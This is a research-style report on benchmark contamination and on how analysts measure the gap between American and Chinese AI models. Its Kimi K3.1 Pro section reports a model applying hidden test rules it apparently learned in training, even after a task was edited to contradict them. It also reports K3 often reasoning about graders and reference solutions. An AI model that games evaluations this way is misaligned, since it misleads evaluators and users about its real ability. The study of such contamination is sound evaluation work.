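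A question counted as leaked only if the model wrote the complete question, all its options and the correct answer together. Capital letters and spacing could differ, but a paraphrase didn't count. For programming problems, the model had to reproduce the benchmark's own solution, so a different program that worked didn't count. The solved examples and the question the model was answering were excluded because the model could have copied them from its input.

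In one output, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base solved problem 66 of HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems from OpenAI, and then wrote out problems 67 to 70 in order, each with the official solution. Its copy of problem 67 included the original's misspelling "examble". In another output, ERNIE answered a question from OpenBookQA, a set of 500 elementary science questions, and then wrote 15 more. Fourteen of them matched test questions completely, again in the order of the test set.

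The typo and the sequence are both hard to explain without exposure to the test. The sequence also suggests that the training data contained a copy of the test file, because scattered discussions of single questions would not preserve the order.

The table shows the share of questions each model reproduced from five of the benchmarks. GSM8K contains school arithmetic problems, and GPQA-Main contains 448 graduate-level science questions.

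| Base model | Developer | HumanEval | OpenBookQA | GSM8K | GPQA-Main | MMLU |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | Baidu | 96.3% | 85.4% | 80.1% | 34.6% | 6.9% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | Xiaomi | 73.8% | 0% | 4.4% | 0% | 0.5% |
| Hy3-preview | Tencent | 6.7% | 0% | 5.1% | 0% | <0.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek | 9.1% | 0% | 0.8% | 0% | <0.1% |

These figures don't show how the questions got into the training data. HumanEval is old and widely copied, so any large collection of web text probably contains parts of it. That explanation fits OpenBookQA less well, because ERNIE reproduced 85% of it and the other three models reproduced none. Baidu may have added the test to its data, or it may have failed to remove copies that the other companies filtered out.

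A low figure is weaker evidence than a high one. DeepSeek's model reproduced 9.1% of HumanEval's problems together with their official solutions, but 22.0% counting the problems alone. A model that trained on the questions in another order or format might not reproduce them, so a result of zero doesn't prove that they weren't in its training data.

### How much the leaked questions were worth

Qin and colleagues then recalculated each model's scores with every leaked question marked wrong:

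adjusted score = (correct answers to questions that did not leak) / (all questions)

ERNIE's average over the 20 benchmarks fell from 85.17 to 68.55, which moved it from first place to last. DeepSeek's fell only from 77.95 to 76.48.

The adjustment is deliberately strict: it gives a model no credit for leaked questions, even those it could have answered without memorizing them. On OpenBookQA, ERNIE's score falls from 98.6% to 14.2%, but the most it could have kept was 14.6%, since the other 85.4% of questions had leaked. DeepSeek's model reproduced none of that test and still scored 95.8%, so a strong model can evidently answer most of the questions without having memorized them. ERNIE's adjusted average of 68.55 is therefore a conservative figure and a poor estimate of its ability.

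A more lenient calculation from the published figures leaves the leaked questions out instead of marking them wrong. The last column of this table gives the results.

| Base model | Original average | Leaked questions marked wrong | Leaked questions left out |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 | 84.2 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 | 80.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 | 79.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 | 77.9 |

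By this calculation, ERNIE loses only a point and stays first. This is probably too generous, because a model that can write out 427 of the 500 OpenBookQA questions has probably trained on the other 73 as well, even though it didn't reproduce them in the test. On HumanEval, the calculation uses only the six remaining problems.

GPQA gives a better idea of how much the leaks helped ERNIE, because its questions are hard and about two-thirds of them did not appear in ERNIE's output. ERNIE answered about 76% of the leaked questions correctly but only 50% of the rest. The other three models scored between 48% and 51% on the whole test, so ERNIE's eight-point lead comes entirely from the leaked questions. Those questions might be easier than the others. Scoring DeepSeek's model on the same two groups would check this, but the study doesn't give those scores.

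On MMLU, by contrast, ERNIE scored about 86.5% on the questions it did not reproduce, higher than any of the other three models scored on the full exam. So the leaks seem to explain ERNIE's lead on some tests but not others, and neither average is enough to determine how good the model is.

Even the other models' small losses are partly false alarms. WinoGrande pairs sentences that differ in one word and have opposite answers. A model that sees one sentence of a pair can often write the other, and all four models did so for 13 to 14% of the test. Qin and colleagues say these matches are not evidence of leakage, but still count them as wrong in their adjusted score. The matches account for about a third of DeepSeek's 1.5-point loss.

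The adjustment lowered the four Chinese models' scores by between 1.3 and 16.6 points. Lowering every Chinese model's score by the same amount would therefore be unfair to DeepSeek and Tencent, and might be too lenient toward Baidu. The results also apply only to the models tested. DeepSeek-V4-Flash is smaller than V4-Pro, and later training can introduce leaks that a base model doesn't have.

### Hidden grading rules in Kimi K3.1 Pro

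The best evidence of a leak during later training concerns Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot AI announced in October 2026. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes it as Kimi K3 with further training after the base stage. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot gave it substantially more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. Because the two models share a base, comparing them mainly shows what the later training changed.

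In its announcement, Moonshot reported a score of 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which gives an agent a written task to carry out on a computer's command line and checks the result with tests the agent cannot see. *Kimi K3.1 Pro Recalls and Enforces Hidden Test Rules*, a November 3 technical report by Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker of R40 Research, examined what the model wrote while it worked. According to a summary by Qin and colleagues, in 23.3% of its attempts K3.1 Pro stated rules found only in the hidden tests as if they were part of its instructions, while K3 never did. When Schaeffer and Räuker edited a task to contradict such a rule, K3.1 Pro kept applying the rule.

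Qin and colleagues repeated the check, with one attempt at each of 63 tasks. A language model searched the agents' reasoning for hidden rules that had not appeared in the instructions or in earlier tool results. It found candidates on nine tasks (14.3%) for K3.1 Pro and on one (1.6%) for K3. If the underlying rates were equal, a difference this large would occur by chance less than 2% of the time. The researchers also asked both models to list their instructions, and supplied the opening words of their reasoning to encourage an answer. K3.1 Pro then stated hidden rules on 34 of 66 tasks, and K3 did so on six.

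One of these tasks is to write a four-part harmonization in the style of a Bach chorale. The instructions give no vocal ranges, but K3.1 Pro listed all four ranges that the hidden tests use. This isn't conclusive, since the usual soprano, alto, tenor and bass ranges are in any harmony textbook. General knowledge is a weaker explanation for what K3.1 Pro did in another task, about radioactivity in food. It considered adding a correction to its calculation but left it out, despite a doubt about the physics, because it decided that the instructions prohibited the correction. The instructions contained no such prohibition, and the result was within the range that the hidden test accepts.

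An automatic judge can misclassify a good guess as recall, which is presumably why K3 also has a few candidates. But both models had the same tasks and the same judge, so guessable rules alone don't explain the difference between them. The most natural explanation is that K3.1 Pro's later training included these tasks or material derived from their tests.

The effect on K3.1 Pro's score is unknown, because Qin and colleagues don't say how many of the nine tasks it passed. If it passed all nine only because of recall, recall raised its score on those 63 tasks by about 14 points. Recall could also have helped on tasks where the model never mentioned a hidden rule.

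K3 shows more signs of optimization for benchmarks than of leaked rules. In *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3*, LatchBio, a company that makes software for biologists, searched for keywords in what several models wrote during biology tasks. K3 referred to a grader, a reference solution or the way the test was made in about 61% of its runs, compared with 28% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 10 to 14% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models and zero for xAI's Grok 4.5. K3 mentioned a grader even in tasks from which LatchBio had removed every reference to testing.

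A model that often thinks about graders hasn't necessarily seen the questions. On these tasks, runs that mentioned graders tended to score lower and used about four times as much text. LatchBio cautions that the other models may think about graders just as much but write about it less openly. American developers often show outsiders only a summary of a model's reasoning, so a keyword search would find fewer mentions of graders.

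### What OpenAI found in American models

Outsiders can't run the continuation test on the leading American companies' closed models, because the companies don't release the base versions. OpenAI used another method to look for leaks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had published in 2024. The benchmark's 500 tasks come from real bug reports in 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives the report and the old code and must write a fix, which hidden tests from the project then check.

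OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) covers three American models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. For each task, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the description, the official fix and the tests, then had it prompt one of the three models over 15 turns to test what that model had memorized. A second model checked that GPT-5's prompts had not revealed the answer.

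All three models could reproduce the official fix or exact details of the task description for at least some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's ID, produced the exact change to a rule for valid usernames. OpenAI concluded that every model it tested had seen some of the tasks and solutions in training. It stopped reporting its scores on the benchmark and recommended that other developers stop too.

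Remembering the official fix can help a model pass, because some of the tests are unfair to anyone who has not seen it. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that OpenAI's earlier model o3 had not consistently solved, and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. One test imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the task description, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails.

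GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a new setting called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't clearly specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned the setting and roughly when the project introduced it. This is close to what K3.1 Pro did with hidden rules, but the information was also in the project's public release notes, so GPT-5.2 could have learned it without seeing SWE-bench.

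Later coding benchmarks have the same weakness. *What the Specification Did Not Say* (Ding, 2026) found that 25 of the 98 graded tasks in SWE-Milestone had a test that depended on a name or file location that the description did not state and an agent could not infer. Parts of the code with such a dependency failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar parts without one. An agent that remembers the original code therefore has an advantage. Removing the affected tests changed scores on individual projects but hardly changed the order of the leaderboard.

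OpenAI didn't test any Chinese models or report how many tasks each American model had memorized, so its results can't show whether contamination is worse in GPT-5.2 or in ERNIE. The two methods also aren't comparable. ERNIE wrote out test questions unprompted after solving another problem, while OpenAI's questioner knew the solutions and could try one approach after another. OpenAI's method is better at drawing out a faint memory, but it provides less information about how strong the memory is.

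Outsiders can check some smaller American models for leaked questions more directly. The Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit, publishes the training data of its OLMo models. *Gaperon* (2025) reports that 24% of MMLU's questions appear word for word in the data for OLMo-2. The models in that study generally did better on those questions. In the humanities, for example, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 14.2 points higher on them than on the other questions. This gap is at best a rough measure of how much a leak raises scores, because the questions found in the data may be easier or may cover topics that come up often in other texts.

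The 24% isn't directly comparable with ERNIE's 6.9% on MMLU, because searching the training data finds every exact copy, whereas the continuation test finds only the text a model reproduces. ERNIE's training data could contain far more of MMLU than its output shows. Where outsiders have been able to examine American models, they have found leaks there too. Uppadhyay and colleagues also list earlier audits that found most of seven multilingual benchmarks in Llama 3.1 8B and all seven in Google's Gemma 2 9B.

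### Comparing falls on new questions

Researchers can get around the problem of access by testing models on new questions, because this requires only the models' answers. If leaks or benchmark-targeted optimization raised Chinese models' scores more than American models', the Chinese models' scores should fall more when the questions change.

MaxxBench, which Gavin Lo and Justin Lo published in October 2026, applies this idea to coding agents. It builds on DeepSWE, a set of 113 programming tasks. According to Epoch AI, DeepSWE's makers limited contamination by writing the tasks from scratch and never submitting the solutions to the projects concerned. Lo and Lo changed the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks, for example by requiring lowercase filenames, and updated the tests to match. They found that small changes sharply lowered many agents' scores.

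Qin and colleagues ran two Chinese models on the original and altered versions of the 89 tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score fell 13.3 points, from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's fell 15.8 points, from 83.8% to 68.0%. The models may have learned the original tasks or habits that suit DeepSWE in particular. But the altered tasks may also be harder, and results from two models with similar drops aren't enough to rule that out. The rerun included no American model, so its results give no reason to think that Chinese models' scores fall unusually far.

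The order of the two models didn't change, although Kimi's lead shrank from 8.0 points to 5.5. So a benchmark can overstate how well both models would do on slightly different work and still rank them correctly.

Another coding benchmark shows how much a test's difficulty affects scores. In October 2026, Cognition, the American company behind the coding agent Devin, released a new edition of FrontierCode with stricter grading and official solutions that change 89% more lines of code than those in the previous edition. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) gives scores on both editions for several American models. Claude Opus 5.5 dropped from 54.6% to 45.5%, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra from 53.3% to 42.8%, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon from 47.5% to 26.3%. The drops of 13 and 16 points on MaxxBench are well within this range. It would be wrong to attribute the whole drop on FrontierCode to memorized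 tasks, because the new edition is harder by design.

Annual exams allow a cleaner comparison because each edition is meant to be about equally difficult. The firm Artificial Analysis tested 19 model versions on both the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a mathematics contest. On the 2025 edition, scores were lower by an average of 13.7 points for the seven Chinese versions and 4.5 points for the 12 Western ones. DeepSeek R1-0528 scored 89.3% on the 2024 questions and 76.0% on the 2025 questions, while OpenAI's o3 scored 90.3% and 88.3%. Human contestants did slightly better in 2025, so the newer edition doesn't seem to have been harder.

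This is the best evidence that Chinese models depended more on familiar questions, but it isn't strong. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant (p = .09), and one large Qwen3 model lost only 2 points. AIME has 30 questions a year, so one question is worth more than 3 points. Two other sets of tests, with different models, showed smaller differences. In GAIR's tests, Chinese models lost 19.4% of their earlier scores and Western ones 15.6%. In tests by the company Vals AI, the losses were 11.2% and 10.8%. All these models date from 2025 or earlier.

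The same comparison gave the opposite result on India's JEE Advanced, the entrance exam for the country's leading engineering institutes. *mmJEE-Eval* (2025) compares scores on questions from 2019 to 2024 with scores on 190 questions from May 2025. On the newer questions, GPT-5 scored 5.3 points lower, o3 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 4.3, while the open models scored about the same or up to 1.9 points higher. With 190 questions, the standard error of a score is about 3 points, so any one of these drops could be due to chance. The open models also trailed by 28 to 37 points, so their scores had less room to fall.

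The AIME and JEE results don't show whether Chinese models' scores fall more than American models' scores on new questions. The AIME results do give a reason to be suspicious of individual models, such as DeepSeek R1-0528, whose score fell much more than that of a rival with the same starting score. But a fall doesn't identify its cause, since a model may have learned the 2024 answers or may have been trained on so many similar problems that it does badly on unfamiliar ones.

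### Why closed models look cleaner

Public evidence of contamination depends partly on what outsiders can examine. If a company publishes a base model, anyone can run the continuation test on it, and rivals can use the results against the company. Outsiders can learn much less from a finished model that a company only sells access to, because the company has trained it to stop after an answer and may have trained it not to recite long texts. Researchers can still question such a model, as OpenAI did, but they may find little evidence even if the test questions did leak into its training data.

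Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model trained on a certain test, and that an audit would detect this 80% of the time in an open base model and 20% of the time in a closed model, with no false alarms. If the audit finds nothing, the chance that the model trained on the test falls to 17% for the open model but only to 44% for the closed one. These detection rates are invented, but the same reasoning applies to any audit that works better on open models. Finding nothing in GPT-6.2 Astra would be weaker evidence that it hadn't trained on the test than finding nothing in DeepSeek's base model.

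Openness can therefore help a company as well as hurt it. DeepSeek and Tencent can point to an outside study in which marking every detected leaked question as wrong lowered their base models' scores by less than two points. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have no comparable evidence for their leading models. They could provide such evidence without releasing any weights by searching their own training data for test questions and publishing the results, or by letting an independent auditor do so.

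Altered tasks need less cooperation, because anyone who can pay for access could run two leading American agents on the 89 MaxxBench tasks and their originals, with the same software and number of attempts that Qin and colleagues used. If the American agents also lost about 15 points, the Chinese models' drops would most likely come from something common to both countries, such as harder tasks or similar training. If they lost only two or three, we would have much better reason to think that DeepSWE had overstated the Chinese models' ability.

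## Why one index reports near parity and another a lag of months

Even when no test questions have leaked, analysts can reach very different conclusions depending on how they convert scores into a gap between two countries. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, concluded in April that the gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed", with the best American model leading by 2.7%. Caixin covered it under the headline *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). Earlier that year, Epoch AI had found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a lag of at least four months and at most 14.

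### Where the 2.7% comes from

Stanford's figure is based on users' votes on Arena, the website formerly called Chatbot Arena. A statistical model turns the votes into scores similar to the Elo ratings of chess players. If model A scores d points more than model B, A's expected share of the votes, ignoring ties, is

share = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>−d/400</sup>)

This is the same logistic curve as in IRT, with a rival model's rating in place of the question's difficulty. One unit of ability on the IRT scale corresponds to about 174 Arena points.

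In March 2026, the top American model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 1,503, and the top Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, scored 1,464. With a 39-point lead, Claude would be expected to win 55.6% of votes against Dola-Seed.

The 2.7% American lead is 39 points divided by a score of 1,464. This percentage has no fixed meaning, because the zero point of Arena's scale is arbitrary. Subtracting 1,000 from every score would raise the lead to 8.4%, and adding 1,000 would lower it to 1.6%, but the models' order and expected votes would stay the same either way.

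The expected share of votes is a better guide to how the gap has changed. In May 2023, GPT-4 scored more than 1,300 and the best Chinese model less than 1,000, according to Fortune (2026), which implies that GPT-4 would have won at least 85% of the votes between them. By February 2025, the gap had narrowed to 5 points, which gave OpenAI's o1 an expected 50.7% of the votes against DeepSeek-R1. By March 2026, it had widened again.

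Arena scores can also reflect how well a company has adapted to Arena. In a 2025 analysis cited by Stanford HAI, Singh and others argue that companies may test several versions of a model before one appears on the public ranking, and that training on Arena-style data raises scores. Critics accused Meta of using specialized versions of Llama 4 to improve its ranking, which Meta disputed. Companies in either country could do this, so it's unclear whether it makes the American lead look larger or smaller.

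### Arena scores by language

Stanford used the overall ranking, which pools votes on prompts in all languages. Arena also ranks models by the language of the prompt, but with far fewer votes. In the December 2025 ranking for French prompts in LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025), a Baidu model led a Google model by 1,503 to 1,502. The Baidu model had only 179 votes and a margin of error of 47 points, so its true rank could have been anywhere from first to 38th. Four of the top nine models were Chinese, but most of them had margins of error nearly as large as, or larger than, the 39-point gap in the overall ranking.

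The pooled score also can't show how the two countries' models compare for people who write in Chinese. These users might prefer Dola-Seed to Claude even if Claude wins overall, and an analyst would need enough votes on Chinese prompts to find out.

### How the ECI combines benchmarks

Epoch's figure comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which uses benchmark scores instead of votes. In simplified form, the index applies the IRT formula to whole benchmarks instead of single questions:

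expected score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. Epoch estimates all these values from a large table of results.

Most models have taken only some of the benchmarks. Suppose one group of models took tests 1 and 2, model B took only test 1, and model C only test 2. The group's results show how hard the two tests are relative to each other, so B and C can be compared. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, calls this "stitching" benchmarks together.

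The ECI's units are also arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and scores all other models relative to those two. One way to interpret the points is to compare them with the time horizon measured by the evaluation group METR, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. According to Epoch AI, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of that time when the ECI was launched.

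Other data support the index's general ordering. *Messier* (2026) fitted a simpler IRT model to a separate collection of results from AI agents, and its ranking of 74 models broadly agreed with Epoch's. But rankings easily agree when the models differ widely in strength, as the Nordic and Baltic exams showed, so this agreement is only weak evidence about the order of two models near the top.

*Frontier Lag* (2026) reports that the benchmarks cover coding, mathematics, agent tasks, knowledge and writing. The ones Epoch AI says it runs itself, such as GPQA Diamond, FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified, are in English. If English tests are somewhat harder for models trained on more Chinese, the index will understate those models' capability.

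### Reading a lag from the index

To measure the lag on a given day, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese score so far and finds when the leading American model was last at that level or below. Scores within 1 point of each other count as equal. Epoch repeats this for every day and averages the results.

The table applies the same rule to three dates, using Epoch AI's scores published in September 2026. These scores differ slightly from those behind the original finding because Epoch re-estimates the whole index as results come in.

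| Date | Best American model | Best Chinese model | Gap in points | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| May 6, 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo (127.6) | Yi-34B (117.0) | 10.6 | 13.7 |
| August 7, 2025 | GPT-5 (150.0) | Qwen3-235B-Thinking (144.8) | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| March 15, 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro (158.6) | Kimi K2.5 (148.2) | 10.3 | 7.3 |

The gap in points was almost the same in May 2024 and March 2026, but the lag was nearly twice as long in 2024 because the American frontier was advancing more slowly. Epoch AI notes that GPT-4 led the index for about a year. During that time, the Chinese lag grew by a day every day, even though the leader was hardly improving. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for earlier kinds of models, so a 10-point gap now represents much less time.

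A shorter lag therefore does not by itself show that Chinese models have come closer in ability. The comparison with 2024 is rough because Yi-34B's true score could plausibly have been from 110 to 120. The same caution applies, though, to any average that spans both periods.

### Looking back and looking forward

Epoch's lag measures how long ago the leaders first reached the level that the trailing side has now. People often misread it as a forecast that Chinese developers will match today's best American model in seven months. The time they need to catch up can be very different from the lag Epoch measures.

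When OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, the backward-looking lag was less than four months, because the best Chinese score at that point was one that American models had passed in April. The forward-looking lag that day was eight months, because the first Chinese model to score above GPT-5, GLM-5.1, came out on April 7, 2026.

GPT-5's release did not change the backward-looking lag. A new American model affects that lag only after Chinese models have passed the previous leaders, while the forward-looking lag changes as soon as the new model exists. If both sides improved smoothly at the same speed, the two lags would be equal. They differ when the frontier jumps or the ability gap is growing or shrinking.

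The forward-looking lag is usually more useful for policy, but it can only be forecast until the trailing side catches up. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (July 2026), the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 used a preliminary ECI score for Kimi K3 to estimate a backward-looking lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. Extending the trend of the best Chinese models gave a forward-looking lag of 11 months behind Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Using the faster trends of Moonshot or Z.ai alone reduced this to just under nine months. These forecasts assume that past trends continue, and Mythos Preview's score was an estimate converted from Anthropic's own version of the index.

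### How an 8-point gap became a four-month lag

Epoch AI's May 2026 study of open-weight models shows how much a lag depends on the rule used to calculate it. The study is also informative about China because most leading Chinese models were open-weight. It found that the best open-weight models trailed the frontier by an average of 8 points and four months between January 1 and May 28.

Those two numbers seem inconsistent. At 14 points a year, the frontier takes nearly seven months to rise 8 points. Epoch compares the 8 points to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight and a half months apart.

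Most of the difference comes from the definition of catching up. Epoch resampled its benchmark scores many times and re-estimated the index for each sample. It counted an open-weight model as level with an older leader if the open-weight model came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples, so a model with a clearly lower score could still count as having caught up. When Epoch required a higher score instead, the average lag rose to six months.

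On May 28, for example, GPT-5.5 Pro led with a score of 159.4, and the best open-weight model, Kimi K2.6, scored 151.6. The first leading model to score above 151.6 was Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), on November 18, 2025, so the lag was 6.3 months under the strict rule. If Kimi K2.6 scored higher than Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro (154.2) in at least 5% of the samples, it would count as level with both. With the same scores, the lag would then run only from the release of GPT-5.3 Codex on February 5, 2026, which is less than four months.

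A model with fewer benchmark results has a more uncertain score. Under the 5% rule, that uncertainty makes it easier for the model to count as level with a stronger one, so having less data can shorten the reported lag.

The remaining month probably arises mostly because the frontier rises in jumps. Kimi K2.6's score lies between GPT-5's and Gemini 3 Pro's. On a smooth trend, American models would have reached that level between August and November 2025, but Epoch's method measures the lag from November, when a higher-scoring model appeared.

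The difference between this four-month lag and the earlier seven-month one doesn't show that Chinese models gained three months, because the earlier study covered 2023 to 2025 and counted scores as equal only if they were within 1 point. A previous Epoch AI study of open-weight models, from October 2025, had found an average lag of three months, so by that measure the lag had grown slightly. Readers need to know the rule for ties before comparing any of these figures with others, such as the eight months CAISI reported for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

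### How both headlines can be true

Arena scores can also be converted into a lag. The top American score rose from 1,405 in February 2025 to 1,503 in March 2026, or about 7.5 points a month. At that pace, a 39-point lead equals a lag of about five months. This is a rough estimate from two dates, but it is close to the lag of about seven months given by the ECI scores for March 2026, so most of the apparent contradiction disappears. When the best models improve quickly, a model can be several months behind and still win 44% of the votes.

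The two indexes also compared different models. The ECI scores that Epoch published in September include no ByteDance model, so the calculation for March left out Dola-Seed, the Chinese model that led on Arena. If Dola-Seed was also stronger than Kimi K2.5 on Epoch's benchmarks, the seven-month lag is an overestimate.

The two indexes even ranked American companies differently. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro led the ECI in March, 3.6 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, but on Arena, Claude was 22 points ahead of OpenAI's best model. This is partly because Arena and the ECI measure different things. Many Arena prompts are ordinary requests that several models can handle well, so votes often depend on which answer is more pleasant to read. Stanford used scores that adjust for length and formatting, but this adjustment can't remove all the effects of taste. The ECI depends more on hard problems with checkable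 answers, where a small advantage in ability can decide whether a model succeeds. It doesn't measure whether people like the answers, and it can underrate a model that is excellent in one specialized field.

The ECI may also understate the lag, because many of its benchmarks are public. *How far behind are open models?* compared open and closed models on nine public benchmarks and eight held-out ones, whose makers keep the questions from the public and developers. It measured the months between the first closed model and the first open model to reach a certain score, such as 40%. The lag was four to six months on the public benchmarks but eight to ten on the held-out ones. Results for Chinese open models alone were nearly the same from July 2024 onward.

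Contamination and benchmark-targeted optimization could explain this difference, since both raise scores more on public tests. The kind of task may matter too, because all three of the tests classified as reasoning were held-out. Testers also often run open models through outside hosting companies to protect their questions, and a faulty setup can lower the scores. Some of the tests weren't fully held-out. For example, OpenAI had access to most of the problems in FrontierMath, which could have helped closed models. The eight-to-ten-month lag may therefore be too high, but the difference is large enough that a lag based mostly on public benchmarks should be treated as a low estimate.

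Both measures also leave out unreleased models. If American companies hold back more of their strongest models than Chinese companies do, the measures understate the gap between the countries.

### Bloomberg Intelligence's shrinking percentage

By another measure, the gap appeared to close quickly later in 2026. The research firm Bloomberg Intelligence put the American lead at 9% in May and 6% in June, down from averages of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported that the lead was about 3% by October and gave this figure alongside Stanford's 2.7%, although the two numbers measure different things.

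The 3% is based on LiveBench, a set of questions and tasks scored out of 100. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and the leading Anthropic model 83.4, according to 观察者网's *最新报告：美国对华AI领先优势降至3%，历史最低* (2026). The difference is 2.3 points, or 2.8% of the higher score. Unlike Arena's scale, this one has a real zero, so adding 1,000 to every score would make no sense. But the percentage still depends on what an analyst counts. If the analyst counts points lost instead of points earned, the gap is 14%, because DeepSeek lost 18.9 points and Anthropic's model lost 16.6.

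The percentage also depends on how hard the test is. If we treat all the questions as equally difficult, the logistic formula puts the two models 0.16 units of ability apart. With the same difference in ability on a harder test, DeepSeek would score about 36% if Anthropic's model scored 40%, making the American lead 9%. Some of the fall since May could therefore come from both countries' models approaching the maximum score.

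The top scores are also a poor guide to the rest of the field. 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek新模型V4.1 Flash发力，中美顶尖AI模型跑分差距缩至3%* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's model ranked sixth on LiveBench and that only three of the top 15 models were Chinese. A single strong release can shrink the gap between the best Chinese and American models in a month, even if most of the leading models still come from one country.

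## The dispute over DeepSeek V4 Pro

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 Pro in April 2026. In DeepSeek's published results, the model was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, American models that were then about two months old. But CAISI, which is part of NIST, tested V4 Pro the same month and found that it performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. Only two benchmarks, GPQA Diamond and SWE-bench Verified, appear in both sets of results.

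### What DeepSeek claimed

"About level" is a fair description of DeepSeek's table. Of its 22 benchmarks, 15 have percentage scores for V4 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6. On those 15, V4 Pro averages 70.1, GPT-5.4 70.2 and Opus 4.6 67.7. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is ahead of all three, at 73.0. Two of the 15 are sets of short factual questions, on which V4 Pro beat GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 by 8 to 13 points. Without those two, V4 Pro trails GPT-5.4 by 1.7 points and leads Opus 4.6 by 1.3.

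In *DeepSeek-V4*, the company acknowledges that the model's reasoning falls slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and estimates that it trails the frontier by three to six months. It also rates V4 Pro slightly below the leading closed models on agent tasks. DeepSeek's estimate of the lag is therefore closer to the other side's estimate of eight months than the benchmark tables suggest.

### How CAISI got from scores to months

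CAISI used nine benchmarks covering cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It describes two of them as held-out and uncontaminated. One is the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation in which the solver has to work out a rule from a few examples. The other is PortBench, which CAISI built. In PortBench, an agent must rewrite a working command-line program in another programming language, and its score is the percentage of hidden test cases that the new version passes.

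CAISI ran V4 Pro on cloud servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings. To check this setup for errors, it repeated DeepSeek's GPQA Diamond test and got 90.4%, close to DeepSeek's 90.1%. A faulty setup is therefore unlikely to explain low scores on question-and-answer tests.

The check is less informative about agent tasks, where the tools and the token limit also matter. On SWE-bench Verified, V4 Pro scored 80.6% with DeepSeek's in-house software and 74% with CAISI's. Opus 4.6 scored only about 2 points lower in CAISI's report than in DeepSeek's. The difference between these drops could be due to chance, since each score has a standard error of roughly 2 to 3 points, but it is a reason to run a similar check on an agent benchmark.

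To combine the results, CAISI fitted the basic IRT formula to 35 models and 16 benchmarks, treating each task as an exam question. The five domains had equal weight, as did the benchmarks within each domain. CAISI then put the models' abilities on a scale like Arena's, where a lead of d points multiplies the odds of solving a task by

10<sup>d/400</sup>

GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the comparison, scored 1,260, Opus 4.6 scored 999, and V4 Pro scored 800. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over V4 Pro means its odds of solving a given task are about 14 times V4 Pro's. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it 93% of the time and Opus 4.6 76%.

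A factor of 14 seems too large for the underlying scores. The biggest difference in odds on any one benchmark is about fivefold, excluding a mathematics test on which GPT-5.5 made no mistakes. The factor of 14 could still be right, because averaging over easy and hard tasks hides part of the difference. Suppose V4 Pro solves 95% of the easy half of a test and 5% of the hard half. A model with 14 times the odds on every task would solve 99.6% and 43%. The averages are 50% and 71%, which differ by a factor of only 2.5 in odds.

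Converting the point gap to months depends on how fast the American frontier was improving. If GPT-5 also had about 800 points, the frontier rose by 460 points in the eight and a half months before GPT-5.5 came out, or about 54 points a month. At that rate, V4 Pro's margin of error of 28 points either way equals only about two weeks. The lag would be six months, the top of DeepSeek's range, only if CAISI had underrated V4 Pro by about 135 points.

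The margin of error doesn't cover the choice of tests, however, or the possibility that the statistical model fits badly. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) points out that standard IRT tools were developed for human exams. AI comparisons usually have fewer test-takers and far more questions, and the models' abilities may be bunched together. CAISI says it chose the simplest version of IRT because that version is easy to use and predicts results well.

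### Where V4 Pro fell behind

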